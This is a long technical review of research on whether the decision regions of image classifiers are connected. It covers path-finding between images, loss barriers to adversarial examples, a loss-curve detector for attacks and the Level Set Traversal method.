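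Such gaps do matter in other networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give essentially the same formula for the kinks of ReLU and a method for any network made of piecewise-linear layers. They applied it to a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along a line where only the distance to the other aircraft varied, a plot from sampled points showed only the advice "weak left", but the exact computation found a stretch of "strong left" in the middle.

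With several hidden layers, the method first splits the segment at the points where units in the first layer switch on or off. Each piece enters the second layer as a straight segment, and the method splits it again in the same way. For L layers of d ReLU units, the number of pieces can grow as d^L. However, most units never switch along a given segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

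### What the experiments leave open about width

Even if an exact check confirmed the two paths, it would not show how common such paths are. Nguyen and colleagues show one path for each network and do not report how many sources, targets and waypoints they tried, or how often the path kept its label. A success rate would have been useful because the theorem does not guarantee a path with a single turn next to an image of another class. The one-step attack can also fail, and the second experiment started from a 4 on which it had worked.

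The experiments also don't show what causes the paths. Nguyen and colleagues varied the network's width only on data in the plane and trained no wider network on the digits. A test of whether narrowness is responsible for the paths between digits would train networks with more than 784 hidden units on the same images and try the same kind of path in each. If the paths kept their label just as often in those networks, the width would not explain them.

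That outcome is likely for the rotated 1s because the images lie on a curve, which makes the task much easier than it is for the blue, red and blue strip. Rotation hardly changes the total squared brightness of an image. Among images with the same total, the overlap with the unrotated 1 (the sum of the products of corresponding pixels) depends only on the distance from it, and shrinks as that distance grows. In a stroke 20 pixels tall, rotating by 5 degrees moves each tip by about 0.9 pixels, and rotating by 15 degrees moves it by about 2.6. Every blue image should therefore overlap less with the unrotated 1 than any red image.

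A classifier that computes this overlap and outputs "blue" below some threshold would then label all 4,000 images correctly. It needs no hidden layer, and its blue region is everything on one side of a flat surface. That region is convex, so the straight line from a 1 that tilts left to a 1 that tilts right stays blue. The image halfway along that line is a faint, narrow X. A much wider network could learn a similar rule, and separating the two blue groups would not reduce its training error. The theorem explains why the network with 784 units could not have separated them, but a network without that restriction may well leave them connected too.

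Nguyen and colleagues do not report what happens on the direct line between source and target. If that whole line is blue, it connects the two groups without the adversarial image. The detour would still show that the blue region comes very close to a red image, but an attack on that image is enough to show this. In both experiments, the attack came first and supplied the waypoint, so no path helped to produce an adversarial example. The paper's conclusion that someone could use such paths to attack narrow networks therefore goes beyond the experiments.

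### Simple classifiers and images without a true label

Nguyen and colleagues use the first experiment to argue against trying to prevent adversarial manipulation with a simple classifier, which can represent only a limited range of functions. They think a richer classifier is a better defense, because a classifier can reproduce the true boundaries only if it is rich enough to model the distribution that generates the data. A classifier that can form only connected regions cannot do this when the true region of a class has separate parts.

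Under this argument, a network can avoid the paths only if it is able to form separate regions. That ability does not guarantee that it will avoid them, since a network that can separate two groups may still join them. The argument also does not imply that a simple classifier is easier to attack at any particular image, as the worked example showed.

Nguyen and colleagues also consider the objection that, with their synthetic data, the path between the two blue groups reveals nothing wrong with the network. Rotated 1s occupy only a thin curve in a space of 784 dimensions, and the data distribution does not determine a correct label anywhere else. A network can therefore join the two groups away from the curve without misclassifying any image that the distribution can produce.

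They reply that the classifier must still make a prediction for every possible image. This alone does not answer the objection, because a prediction cannot be wrong if the input has no true label. The objection is stronger for the faint X on the direct line, which belongs to neither class, than for the waypoint, which a person would still recognise as a nearly upright 1 and assign to the red class.

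The second part of their reply adds a background class for all images that show neither a red nor a blue 1. Every input then has a true label, and the two blue groups become islands surrounded by background. Any path between them has to cross images that are truly background or red, so a network that labels the whole path blue misclassifies part of it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a background class would make the ability to form separate regions even more important, and they put the minimum width at d + 1 units, which is 785 for these images. For a network with one hidden layer, this follows from their theorems, but a network of that width also needs background examples in its training data to learn to keep the islands apart.

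## Are the decision regions of large image classifiers connected?

A year before the width theorem appeared, Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between images to find out whether networks that classify photographs give each class one large region or, as most people then believed, many small ones scattered around the data. Their method starts with a gradual blend from one image to another and adjusts this path wherever the label changes.

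### Repairing a cross-fade

Let a and b be two inputs with the same label. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the midpoint m = (a + b)/2. If it has a different label, replace it with m + r, where r is the shortest step that gives it the label of a and b.
2. Check the labels at closely spaced points on the segments from a to the midpoint and from the midpoint to b. If all of them are right, stop.
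3. Otherwise, apply the whole procedure to a and the midpoint, and again to the midpoint and b.

The step r is a targeted adversarial perturbation that differs from the usual attack only in starting from a blend of two inputs instead of a photograph. Wherever a midpoint needs correcting, the path therefore passes through an adversarial input. The network's label for that input is not always wrong. If a and b both show pumas and the network gives their blend some other label, the correction changes the label to "puma", which a person might also choose for a double exposure of two pumas.

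The procedure cannot cross a real gap. In the earlier example of points on a line, red runs from −1 to 1 and blue lies on both sides. The midpoint between −1.5 and 1.5 is 0, which is red, so the procedure moves it to the nearest blue point, say just above 1. The midpoint between −1.5 and that new point is about −0.25, and it moves to just below −1. Every later midpoint between the two edges falls near 0 and moves back to one of them, so the procedure never ends.

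The procedure also works poorly when the only connection is a long detour. In the worked example where the blue blocks meet only above a height of 45, each correction would raise the path by about a hundredth of a unit, so the path would need thousands of waypoints. So if the procedure ends after a few turns, it has found a connection close to the straight line, which is more than connectedness requires.

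### Three tests on CaffeNet

Fawzi and colleagues applied the procedure to CaffeNet, a convolutional network for the thousand ImageNet classes. They used 1,000 pairs of inputs for each of three tests:

- two images from the validation set, which is separate from the training images, with the same predicted label;
- a validation image and an image with a different predicted label, which they perturbed until the network gave it the label of the first;
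- a validation image and random noise with the overall magnitude of a typical image, perturbed in the same way.

They found a path for every pair. The 2017 version of the paper states that a path always exists. The version published in 2018, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, says only that the evidence hints at this. It also reports similar results for three other ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but gives no separate figures for them.

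The test with perturbed images is the most relevant to linking. When an attack made the classifier label a photograph of a dog as a puma, for example, the procedure looked for a path within the puma region from the perturbed dog to a photograph of a puma. It found a path each time, so the attacks had not pushed the images into isolated pockets. If the same perturbed dog is connected to two puma photographs, joining the two paths connects the photographs through the dog, as two 5s are connected through a 4.

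The paths had ten waypoints on average and were almost straight. Fawzi and colleagues found that they were, on average, 1.0001 times as long as the straight line between their ends. A small sideways detour adds very little length, so a path of this length can still stray from the line by up to √(0.0001/2), or about 0.7 per cent, of the distance between its ends. For two photographs that typically differ by 80 grey levels per pixel, this is about 0.6 of a grey level, which makes the path visually indistinguishable from a cross-fade.

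These small deviations matter because the straight line between two images often leaves the region. Fawzi and colleagues drew random blends of two validation images with the same label and found that about 80 per cent kept the label in ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. Many blends on lines that leave the region also keep the label, so the share of lines that stay inside throughout is at most about 80 per cent and may be much lower. Blends of five or more images usually lost the label. In a convex region, blends of any number of images would keep it, so these regions are not convex.

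### What a finite number of checks can establish

Fawzi and colleagues spaced their checks at a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images, and they note that this is not a formal certificate. For photographs that differ by 80 grey levels, neighbouring checks differ by 0.008 of a level, so only a very short stretch with another label could be missed. The exact check for the digit networks does not work for CaffeNet. Some of CaffeNet's layers divide each value by an amount that depends on neighbouring values, so the logits are not piecewise linear along a segment.

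Even exact checks of every path would leave a larger uncertainty, because a region contains infinitely many pairs of points. With no failures among 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the failure rate for such pairs is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If every class had an isolated piece with 1 per cent of its images, about 2 per cent of the pairs would be split between pieces, and the test would almost certainly have found some of them. If the piece held only 0.05 per cent of the images, the test would have missed it more than a third of the time.

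The pairs were also spread over a thousand classes, or about one pair per class, so the results are good evidence about classes in general but weak evidence about any particular class. A test that uses only photographs cannot detect pieces of a region that contain no photographs. Perturbed noise reaches other parts of a region, but only those closest to the original noise.

### Why the width theorem does not apply

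Nguyen and colleagues cite the CaffeNet experiment as related evidence, but their theorem does not cover that network. CaffeNet closely follows the design in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input is a 227 × 227 pixel image with three colour channels, or 154,587 values. The first layer applies 96 filters at steps of four pixels, which gives 55 positions in each direction and 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 values. This layer is almost twice as wide as the input, so the network is not pyramidal.

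The theorem also does not cover CaffeNet's ReLU activations or its max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values.

Other ImageNet networks widen even more. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) reports that the first layer is the widest in the VGG networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet. This layer has at least 3 million values in the VGG networks and at least 800,000 in the other two, compared with 150,528 in an input image.

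The theorem therefore leaves open whether the regions of these networks are connected, and the paths need another explanation.

### Lines between ships

The share of whole lines that stay inside a region is known for a much smaller network. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network receives 200 wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients are weighted sums of pixel values that describe brightness patterns at various places and scales, so a cross-fade between two pictures is also a straight line in the network's input space. The first hidden layer has 700 units, more than three times the number of inputs, so the width theorem does not apply to this network either.

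The network classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary examined the lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set and found that 89 per cent of the lines stayed in the ship region. The least-connected ship had such lines to 220 other ships, and chains of these lines connected every pair.

They conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, but the reported numbers do not establish this. Those numbers include the fewest direct connections that any ship has, whereas a ship at the centre of a star-shaped region would need a direct connection to every other ship.

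A ring can produce the same pattern. If a ring has an outer radius of 1 and a hole of radius 0.17, a fraction (2/π) · arcsin(0.17), or about 11 per cent, of the lines between random points on its outer edge cross the hole. The other 89 per cent stay inside the ring, and chains of these lines connect all the points, yet a ring is not star-shaped. The ship region could still be star-shaped, perhaps around a centre that is not one of the test images, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the ships lie in one connected piece.

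Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also discuss how closely to space the checks. Their activation function is smooth, so it lacks the kinks that made exact checks possible for leaky ReLU, but the network's weights limit how fast its output can change. Suppose that the lead of "ship" over "plane" can change by at most L per unit of distance, and that it is p at one check and q at the next. The lead can reach zero between the two checks only if they are at least (p + q)/L apart, so closer checks would prove that the label stays the same between them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use the limit to guide the spacing but do not report such a proof. For deep networks, limits computed from the weights are often so loose that the checks would have to be extremely close together.

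### Curved paths and hidden layers

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, used another method, the nudged elastic band, to bend the straight line between two images. Chemists developed it to find the easiest route from one arrangement of atoms to another. Gu and Borovykh place a chain of points along the line and shift them step by step to lower the loss for the wanted class, while a spring force between neighbours keeps the points roughly evenly spaced. The aim is to find the path whose highest loss is as low as possible.

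The study tested 25 pairs of images from the same class on a ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10. It also looked for paths between the values that the two images in each pair produce in a hidden layer.

| Where the path runs | Straight line works | Only a curved path works | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input images | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Early hidden layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last layer before the output | 25 | 0 | 0 |

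In the input space, curved paths connected all six pairs that straight lines had failed to connect, and the examples that Gu and Borovykh show needed very few rounds of adjustment. This agrees with the small detours in CaffeNet, although the method is different. However, the sample has only 25 pairs. Straight lines connected 19 of them, which is compatible with any true rate from about 55 to 91 per cent, a range that includes the 89 per cent for ships. If 5 per cent of pairs had no path, a test of 25 pairs would still have a 28 per cent chance of finding a path for every one.

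The result for the last layer was guaranteed for correctly classified images, because each class occupies a convex region of that layer's space.

Only the paths between input images are direct evidence about decision regions. A path in a hidden layer can pass through values that no input produces, as in the network that widens from one unit to two, so it does not establish that two images are connected.

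### From paths to surfaces

In 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether decision regions are simply connected, a stronger property than connectedness. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of a continuous surface, like a stretched disc, that lies inside the region. A ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point while staying in the ring.

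In higher dimensions, only some kinds of hole stop a loop from shrinking to a point. A loop in a ball with a hollow centre can slip around the cavity and shrink, but a loop around an infinitely long pole cannot. In the 784-dimensional space of the digit images, an obstacle of 782 dimensions is enough to stop a loop from shrinking, while a wall between two groups needs 783. A connected region in a high-dimensional space can therefore easily fail to be simply connected.

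Two paths between the same two images form a loop if one of them is followed backwards. If a surface inside the decision region fills this loop, one path can be gradually changed into the other without changing the label. For example, a cross-fade between two pumas could then be changed into a path through a perturbed dog image, because no hole in the region would separate the two paths.

Swaminathan and Akgün took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a loop using Fawzi and colleagues' procedure. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface, starting with a four-sided patch in which every point is a weighted average of the four images. If a grid of points on the patch contains a wrong label, the program divides the patch into four smaller ones. It corrects any new interior corners that have the wrong label with small targeted perturbations, so the surface, like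 the paths, relies on adversarial inputs.

A small patch passes without a grid check if its four corners have the right label and the root-mean-square difference between any two of them, taken over the pixels, is at most half a grey level. The program stops dividing patches after 14 rounds. If any patch still meets neither standard, Swaminathan and Akgün count the loop as unresolved.

The experiment covered one loop for each of the thousand labels in each of six ImageNet networks, and all 6,000 loops met the standard. Two of the networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are transformers, which are built around attention instead of convolutions. Since each loop has four sides, it also produced 24,000 paths between images with the same label.

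| Network | Loops filled | First patch sufficient | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

Most loops needed more than the first patch, which fits the earlier finding that blends of several images often lose their label. The three newer designs, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches than the others. Swaminathan and Akgün do not attribute this to the architecture, because each network had its own set of images and its own regions. Reordering the same four images changed whether the first patch was enough in about a fifth of the classes they tested. They were also able to fill all 800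 extra loops from this reordering.

The original run filled 5,939 of the 6,000 loops. Another 24 had missing outputs, and 37 stopped because of invalid images. Swaminathan and Akgün reran the 24 with the same images. For each of the 37, they replaced one image, or two in one case, with others that had the same predicted label. They do not count the 37 stops as failures, but even if all 37 original loops had been impossible to fill, the success rate would have been 99.4 per cent.

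### Can the method detect a hole?

A program that accepted every loop would produce the same table, so Swaminathan and Akgün also tested a region with a known hole. This region is a ring in two coordinates, and the other 3,070 coordinates can take any value. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, a loop around it was still unresolved after the last round, with 14,732 patches that met neither standard. A loop that did not go around the hole needed only one patch.

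The program detected holes with a radius of half a grey level or more and missed those with a radius of a quarter or less, as expected from the rule for small patches. A patch that covers a hole has corners on different sides of it, so it cannot be much smaller than the hole's width. If the hole is at most half a grey level wide, such a patch can pass. Holes in the region of a trained network may have more complicated shapes, so these radii are not a general limit of detection.

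Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the Swin-T surfaces more densely, at 4,225 points each. Every point on one surface had the right label, but six points on the other did not. Those six all lay in patches that had passed because they were small. The second surface therefore leaves the region in places, but this check does not establish whether a slightly different surface would stay inside it or whether the region has tiny holes there.

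Smaller patches would narrow the uncertainty, but many more would be needed. For 112 loops that the program filled at four size limits, the mean number of patches rose about 36-fold as the limit fell from one grey level to an eighth of a level. At the three limits other than the standard one, the program filled 575 of 588 loops. In the other 13 cases, it failed to correct a corner with the wrong label. The correction method takes at most 50 gradient steps, so these failures may be due to the method and do not show that the loops cannot be filled.

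Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks. An untrained network, whose weights are still random, gave all 10,000 test images the same label. To get a variety of regions to test, they subtracted from each logit its average over the test images, which spread the predictions over more classes. In two networks adjusted this way, they filled 877 of 1,520 loops and left 643 unresolved.

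The difference already appeared in the first patches, where on average 82 per cent of the points checked had the right label in the trained networks, against 7 per cent in the adjusted untrained ones. The adjustment also changes the regions and limits which classes have enough images to test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The unresolved loops may go around holes, or they may only need more than 14 rounds.

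## Does the straight line from an adversarial image to a real image stay in one class?

On ImageNet networks, the straight line from an adversarial image to a real image usually leaves the class. In two studies with thousands of image pairs, confidence in the shared label typically fell close to zero somewhere along this line. One of the studies also tested pairs of real images from the same class, and confidence fell much less between them. Both studies measured confidence, not the predicted label, so a drop does not always mean that the line leaves the class.

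### Bending the line around a loss barrier

Vrabel and colleagues start with two images, A and C, for which GoogLeNet's loss for one class is about 0.0001 or less. The confidence, exp(−loss), is then at least 99.99 per cent. They then look for a path on which it stays almost as high:

1. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points on the line from A to C, and let B be the point where it is highest.
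2. Lower the loss at B by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line. Call the result B′.
3. Check the loss at 500 points on the path that runs straight from A to B′ and then straight to C. If it rises above 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.9 per cent, repeat the procedure on the segment where this happens.

Without the restriction to right angles, gradient descent could simply carry B back along the line towards A, where the loss is already low. The barrier would then still lie between B and C. To keep a step s perpendicular to the line, one can subtract the part of it that points along v = C − A:

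s − ((s · v) / (v · v)) v

This removes one of 150,528 directions, so B can still move in almost any way. Two penalties limit how far it moves. One grows with the squared change in each pixel, and the other with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine-grained noise. Vrabel and colleagues typically run 256 to 2,048 steps.

The procedure resembles the repaired cross-fades of Fawzi and colleagues but is stricter, because a point with the right label still counts as part of a barrier if the classifier's confidence is 90 per cent.

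The two photographs of jackfruit needed only one correction. At a fraction s of the way from A to B′, the image on the new path is

(1 − s)A + sB′ = (1 − s)A + sB + s(B′ − B)

The first two terms give an image on the original line, so the new path is the old cross-fade plus one fixed pattern, B′ − B. This pattern grows stronger towards the bend and fades after it. Vrabel and colleagues note that they find it in much the same way as an attacker finds an adversarial perturbation.

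### A revolver that the network calls a golf ball

Vrabel and colleagues made an adversarial image by altering a photograph of a revolver with 1,024 steps of gradient descent, until GoogLeNet's loss for "golf ball" was very low. They then looked for a path between this image and a photograph of a golf ball. After one correction, both new segments still had barriers well above 0.001. They report that repeating the procedure on each segment removes these barriers too, although they illustrate only the first round. Each round can double the number of segments, so two rounds give a path with up to four segments and three bends.

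Vrabel and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples lie closer than real images to the edge of the set of low-loss inputs because they started as images of another class. With a loss limit of δ, this set is the superlevel set for a confidence of exp(−δ). The altered revolver is near its edge, since the original photograph lies outside the set and only a small perturbation away. But real images also tend to be near an edge, since small perturbations can change their labels. Supporting the hypothesis would require measuring the distance to the edge for both kinds of image, which Vrabel and colleagues do not report.

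Another of their examples suggests that a path can be simple even when an image doesn't look like its class. Starting from random noise, they used gradient descent to create two images that GoogLeNet confidently labels "golf ball". One partly resembles a golf ball, while the other contains only fine patterns with no visible object. A single correction was enough to connect them, and the remaining loss was far below 0.001. However, this is only one pair, and both images already had practically zero loss.

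For pairs of real images, the procedure gave similar results on a vision transformer for ImageNet and on three networks for CIFAR-10. For some transformers trained with more varied images and stronger regularisation, the loss on validation images never fell below about 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence of 95 per cent, so no image could meet the strict loss limit required at the start. In a few informal trials on such networks, Vrabel and colleagues could still connect images at these higher losses, but the paths typically needed three or more segments.

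### Five thousand pairs of each kind

To find out how high barriers usually are, Vrabel and colleagues also measured the loss along straight lines between a large sample of image pairs, again with GoogLeNet. They took seven pairs of validation images from each of the thousand classes and dropped the two pairs per class whose images differed most in loss, which left 5,000 pairs. For another 5,000 pairs, they matched an image from each class with an adversarial image, which they made by altering an image from a random other class so that it received the first image's label. They computed the loss at 250 steps along each line and did not try to bend the lines.

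The gap is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the losses at its two ends. The confidence values in the table below are calculated from the medians.

| | Two real images | Real and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Lowest confidence, median | 17% | 0.25% |
| Gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |
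| Lowest confidence as a share of the confidence at the worse end, median | 63% | 0.5% |

The conversion works for medians because exp(−loss) always falls as the loss rises, so the middle pair stays in the middle. It does not work for means, because a few lines with very high loss can raise the mean loss considerably, while their near-zero confidences hardly affect the mean confidence.

Part of the highest loss on a line between two real images comes from the images themselves. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean highest loss gives the mean loss at the worse end, which is 1.27 for pairs of real images and 0.63 for pairs with an adversarial image. The second value is probably lower because the attack brings the loss of one image close to zero, so only the other image can have a high loss. Lines to adversarial images reach much higher losses even though the loss at their worse end is lower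 on average. The gap excludes the loss at the worse end, and its median is about eleven times as large for lines to adversarial images.

However, one image in each pair carries a perturbation, and the two photographs also show different objects. A blend of a golf ball and a revolver contains a faint revolver, which may lower the confidence in "golf ball" whatever the perturbation does. A control would apply the same optimisation to a photograph of a golf ball, again with "golf ball" as the target, and measure the line to another golf ball. If the barrier along that line stayed low, the different objects would be the more likely cause of the higher barriers. Without this control, the higher barriers show how networks treat images from targeted attacks, but not which difference is responsible.

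### When does a drop in confidence change the label?

If the loss for a class is below log(2), or about 0.69, the classifier's confidence in that class is above one half, so it must assign that label. With a thousand classes, if the loss is above log(1,000), or about 6.91, the classifier must assign a different label. Between these limits, the loss for one class does not determine the label.

Both medians fall between the limits. At a confidence of 17 per cent, the class is still the network's prediction only if every other class has less than 17 per cent, so at least five others must share the remaining 83 per cent. This is possible for a blurred blend, because ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as breeds of dog. At 0.25 per cent, at least 399 other classes would have to share the rest almost equally. Such an even spread is very unlikely, so the typical line from a real image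 to an adversarial one is very probably outside the class at the point where confidence is lowest.

The barriers between real images look worse than the label counts of Fawzi and colleagues, who found that about 80 per cent of blends on GoogLeNet kept their label. But a barrier is the single worst point on a line, whereas their count covers points from everywhere between the images, as does Swaminathan and Akgün's count for blends of four images.

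Fawzi and colleagues required both images in a pair to have the same predicted label, whereas Vrabel and colleagues chose images from the same class and do not mention checking the predictions. The mean loss at the worse end of their lines was 1.27, so some lines probably began or ended outside the region. Vrabel and colleagues do not report how many lines kept the same label throughout, and the barrier heights are not a substitute for that count.

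### The same test on ResNet-50

Balasubramanian and colleagues used a targeted attack to alter a real image x₁ so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would classify it as y₂, the label of another real image x₂. They then measured the model's confidence in y₂ along the straight line from the altered image to x₂.

Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in y₂ was high at both ends of the line and close to zero in between. At any position where the median was close to zero, the classifier had almost no confidence in y₂ on at least half of the lines. The total share of lines with such a drop could be higher, since some lines may have dropped only at other positions. On individual lines, confidence often fell abruptly and irregularly and stayed close to zero over a considerable stretch.

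The result agrees with the one for GoogLeNet, although Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report labels either. They limit the size of the perturbation but do not state the limit, so it is unclear whether a stronger attack would have shortened the low stretch, or whether the altered images looked as much like the originals as in the other study.

They also describe an attack that targets a hidden layer instead of a label. It alters x₁ until its values in that layer, often the last one before the output, are close to those of x₂. Even a perfect match would not guarantee that the classifier stays confident along the straight line between the images, because the blends between them could produce quite different values in that layer. The line would then become a loop in the last hidden layer, and the loop could pass through the regions of other classes.

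Balasubramanian and colleagues call standard attacks "disconnected" in the heading of this experiment, but their evidence covers only straight lines and high confidence. A bent path connected the golf ball and the altered revolver, and bent paths also connected all the perturbed images that Fawzi and colleagues tested on CaffeNet.

### Why the digit paths stayed more confident

In the digit experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, straight lines to adversarial images kept their label. In the path between the two 5s, on the segment from the altered 4 to the target 5, the printed confidence fell from 0.82 at the less confident end to 0.45. The corresponding losses are 0.20 and 0.80, a gap of 0.60. This is close to the median gap of 0.47 for two real images on GoogLeNet and far below the 5.30 for a real and an adversarial image. The printed values show no gap on the other segment of that path or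 on either segment of the path between the rotated 1s.

To see what can go wrong on such a line, let A be the real image, K the photograph that an attacker alters and r the perturbation. A blend of A and the adversarial image is

(1 − t)A + t(K + r) = (1 − t)A + tK + t · r

Halfway along the line, the network receives an equal blend of the two photographs plus half the perturbation r. The attacker chose r to work at full strength on K, and an ordinary attack doesn't test it on blends, so a low loss at the end of the line implies little about the loss in the middle.

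In a network without hidden layers, the confidence at any point on the line is at least as high as at the less confident end, because the network's superlevel sets are convex. Confidence can fall below that level between the ends only because hidden layers bend the line. The digit networks had only one hidden layer, whereas GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have many. Each layer can bend the line again, so a perturbation that helps at one end has more opportunities to fail along the way.

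Depth is a plausible reason for the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect. The digit networks also had two or ten classes instead of a thousand, and their images were small and simple. The digit results come from one published path per network, which may have been an easy one, while the ImageNet results come from thousands of lines.

Vrabel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from CIFAR-10. On a network with five fully connected layers, some pairs of real images had no barrier between them, and many others had barriers that almost vanished after one correction. They did not generally see barrier-free lines on more advanced networks. They suggest that some test images may closely resemble memorised training images, in which case the data would be as responsible as the architecture. The network's first hidden layer has 4,096 units for 3,072 inputs, so the width theorem cannot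 explain the easy connections.

The other part of the explanation, that attacks optimise only an endpoint, is easier to test, because one can optimise a whole path instead. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *MoCo-EA* for pairs of perturbations that make a network mislabel the same photograph. They joined each pair by a curve with one adjustable control point, which they moved to keep the loss for the true class high along the curve. For 25 ImageNet photographs, the network mislabelled every input they tested on the curves. Any wrong label counted, and the label may change along a curve, so this does not establish a path inside a single decision region. The curves also stay close to one photograph, where the network's output has less room to change than between images of a golf ball and a revolver.

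### Recognising an attack by its loss curve

Vrabel and colleagues use the difference in barriers to detect adversarial images. For each class, they choose a reference image with a low loss. After the network labels a new image, they compute the loss for that label along the straight line from the image to the reference image for that class. The barrier should be low if the image is real and the label is right, and high if someone has altered an image from another class.

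The program passes the whole list of losses, together with the image's logits in descending order, to a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier decides according to the most similar earlier examples, not a fixed limit for the barrier. Vrabel and colleagues tested the detector on a benchmark by Harder and colleagues, which applies five untargeted attacks to VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacks are the one-step attack; BIM, which repeats it with smaller steps; PGD, which does the same from a random starting point; and DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

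The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, alongside the best result for each attack among the five other detectors in the benchmark.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, loss curve | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, loss curve | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
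| Carlini-Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

The loss-curve detector is the best at detecting the Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets and DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Vrabel and colleagues state that it beats the other detectors on DeepFool, but another detector does better on CIFAR-100. The comparison is demanding for the loss-curve detector, though, because the "best other" columns combine results from more than one rival. The rivals also used settings chosen separately for each attack, while the loss-curve detector used the same classifier for all five attacks.

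Vrabel and colleagues attribute the pattern to the aims of the attacks. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner push an image towards a particular wrong class, which should produce a distinct barrier, while the other three only push it away from the true class. This explanation fits the poor result for the one-step attack. It fits the results for BIM and PGD less well, because on CIFAR-10 the detector recognised both slightly more often than DeepFool. The detector falls behind on BIM and PGD mainly because other detectors recognise them even more often.

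The detector's success on DeepFool may have another explanation. DeepFool stops just after it crosses the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are nearly equal. The confidence in the new label is then at most about one half, so the loss at the attacked end of the line is at least about 0.69. Most real images probably have a much lower loss, so the detector could recognise many of these attacks from the first value on the curve, even without a barrier. The same may apply to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also keeps its perturbation as small as possible. Vrabel and colleagues found that they could leave out the logits for these two attacks, but the curve still contains the loss at the attacked end. Training the detector on that value alone would show how much the rest of the curve contributes.

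None of the five attacks took the detector into account. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector might defeat it, as has happened to most defences of this kind. They did not test this because the detector is not differentiable, so attackers cannot use its gradients directly.

That is a limited protection, because an attacker can work on the loss curve instead of the detector. With A as the reference image, the attacker would choose r to minimise the sum of the losses

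J((1 − t)A + t(K + r), target)

over several values of t between 0 and 1. This requires only the gradients of the classifier and a good guess at the reference image. A low sum would mean a low barrier, and the detector would then receive a curve like that of a real image. Such perturbations probably exist for many images. Level Set Traversal, another method from Balasubramanian and colleagues, produces images that look like one class and yet have a confident straight line to a chosen real image of another.

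## Can confidence stay high all the way from one image to another class?

Level Set Traversal starts from a photograph of one class and changes it in small steps until it looks like a photograph of another, while the network's confidence in the original class stays high. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the starting photograph the "source" and the photograph it comes to resemble the "target". In an ordinary attack, "target" means the class the attacker wants the network to predict, which here is the source's class.

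### Moving without changing the confidence

Suppose that a path x(t) passes only through inputs with the same loss J for the source class, and therefore the same confidence, exp(−J). The derivative of the loss along the path is then zero. By the chain rule, this means

∇J(x(t)) · x′(t) = 0

where x′(t) is the direction in which the path is heading. Two vectors with a dot product of zero are perpendicular, so a path of constant confidence always runs at right angles to the gradient. An ordinary attack does the opposite and follows the gradient as closely as its limits allow.

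The inputs with exactly the same confidence form a level set. Wherever the gradient of the confidence is not zero, this set is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

A finite step perpendicular to the gradient still changes the confidence slightly, because level sets curve. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends about 1.005 from the centre. These errors can add up over hundreds of steps, so the algorithm includes a correction.

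### One step with numbers

Let x be the current image and g the gradient of the loss at x. On ImageNet, each step works as follows:

1. Take the difference to the target, Δ = target − x.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along the gradient, which leaves Δ − ((g · Δ)/(g · g)) g.
3. Move a hundredth of what is left.
4. Subtract εg to lower the loss, but change no pixel by more than ε = 0.002, or half a grey level.
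5. If the confidence is now more than 0.2 below that of the source, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, continue from the new image, for up to 400 steps.

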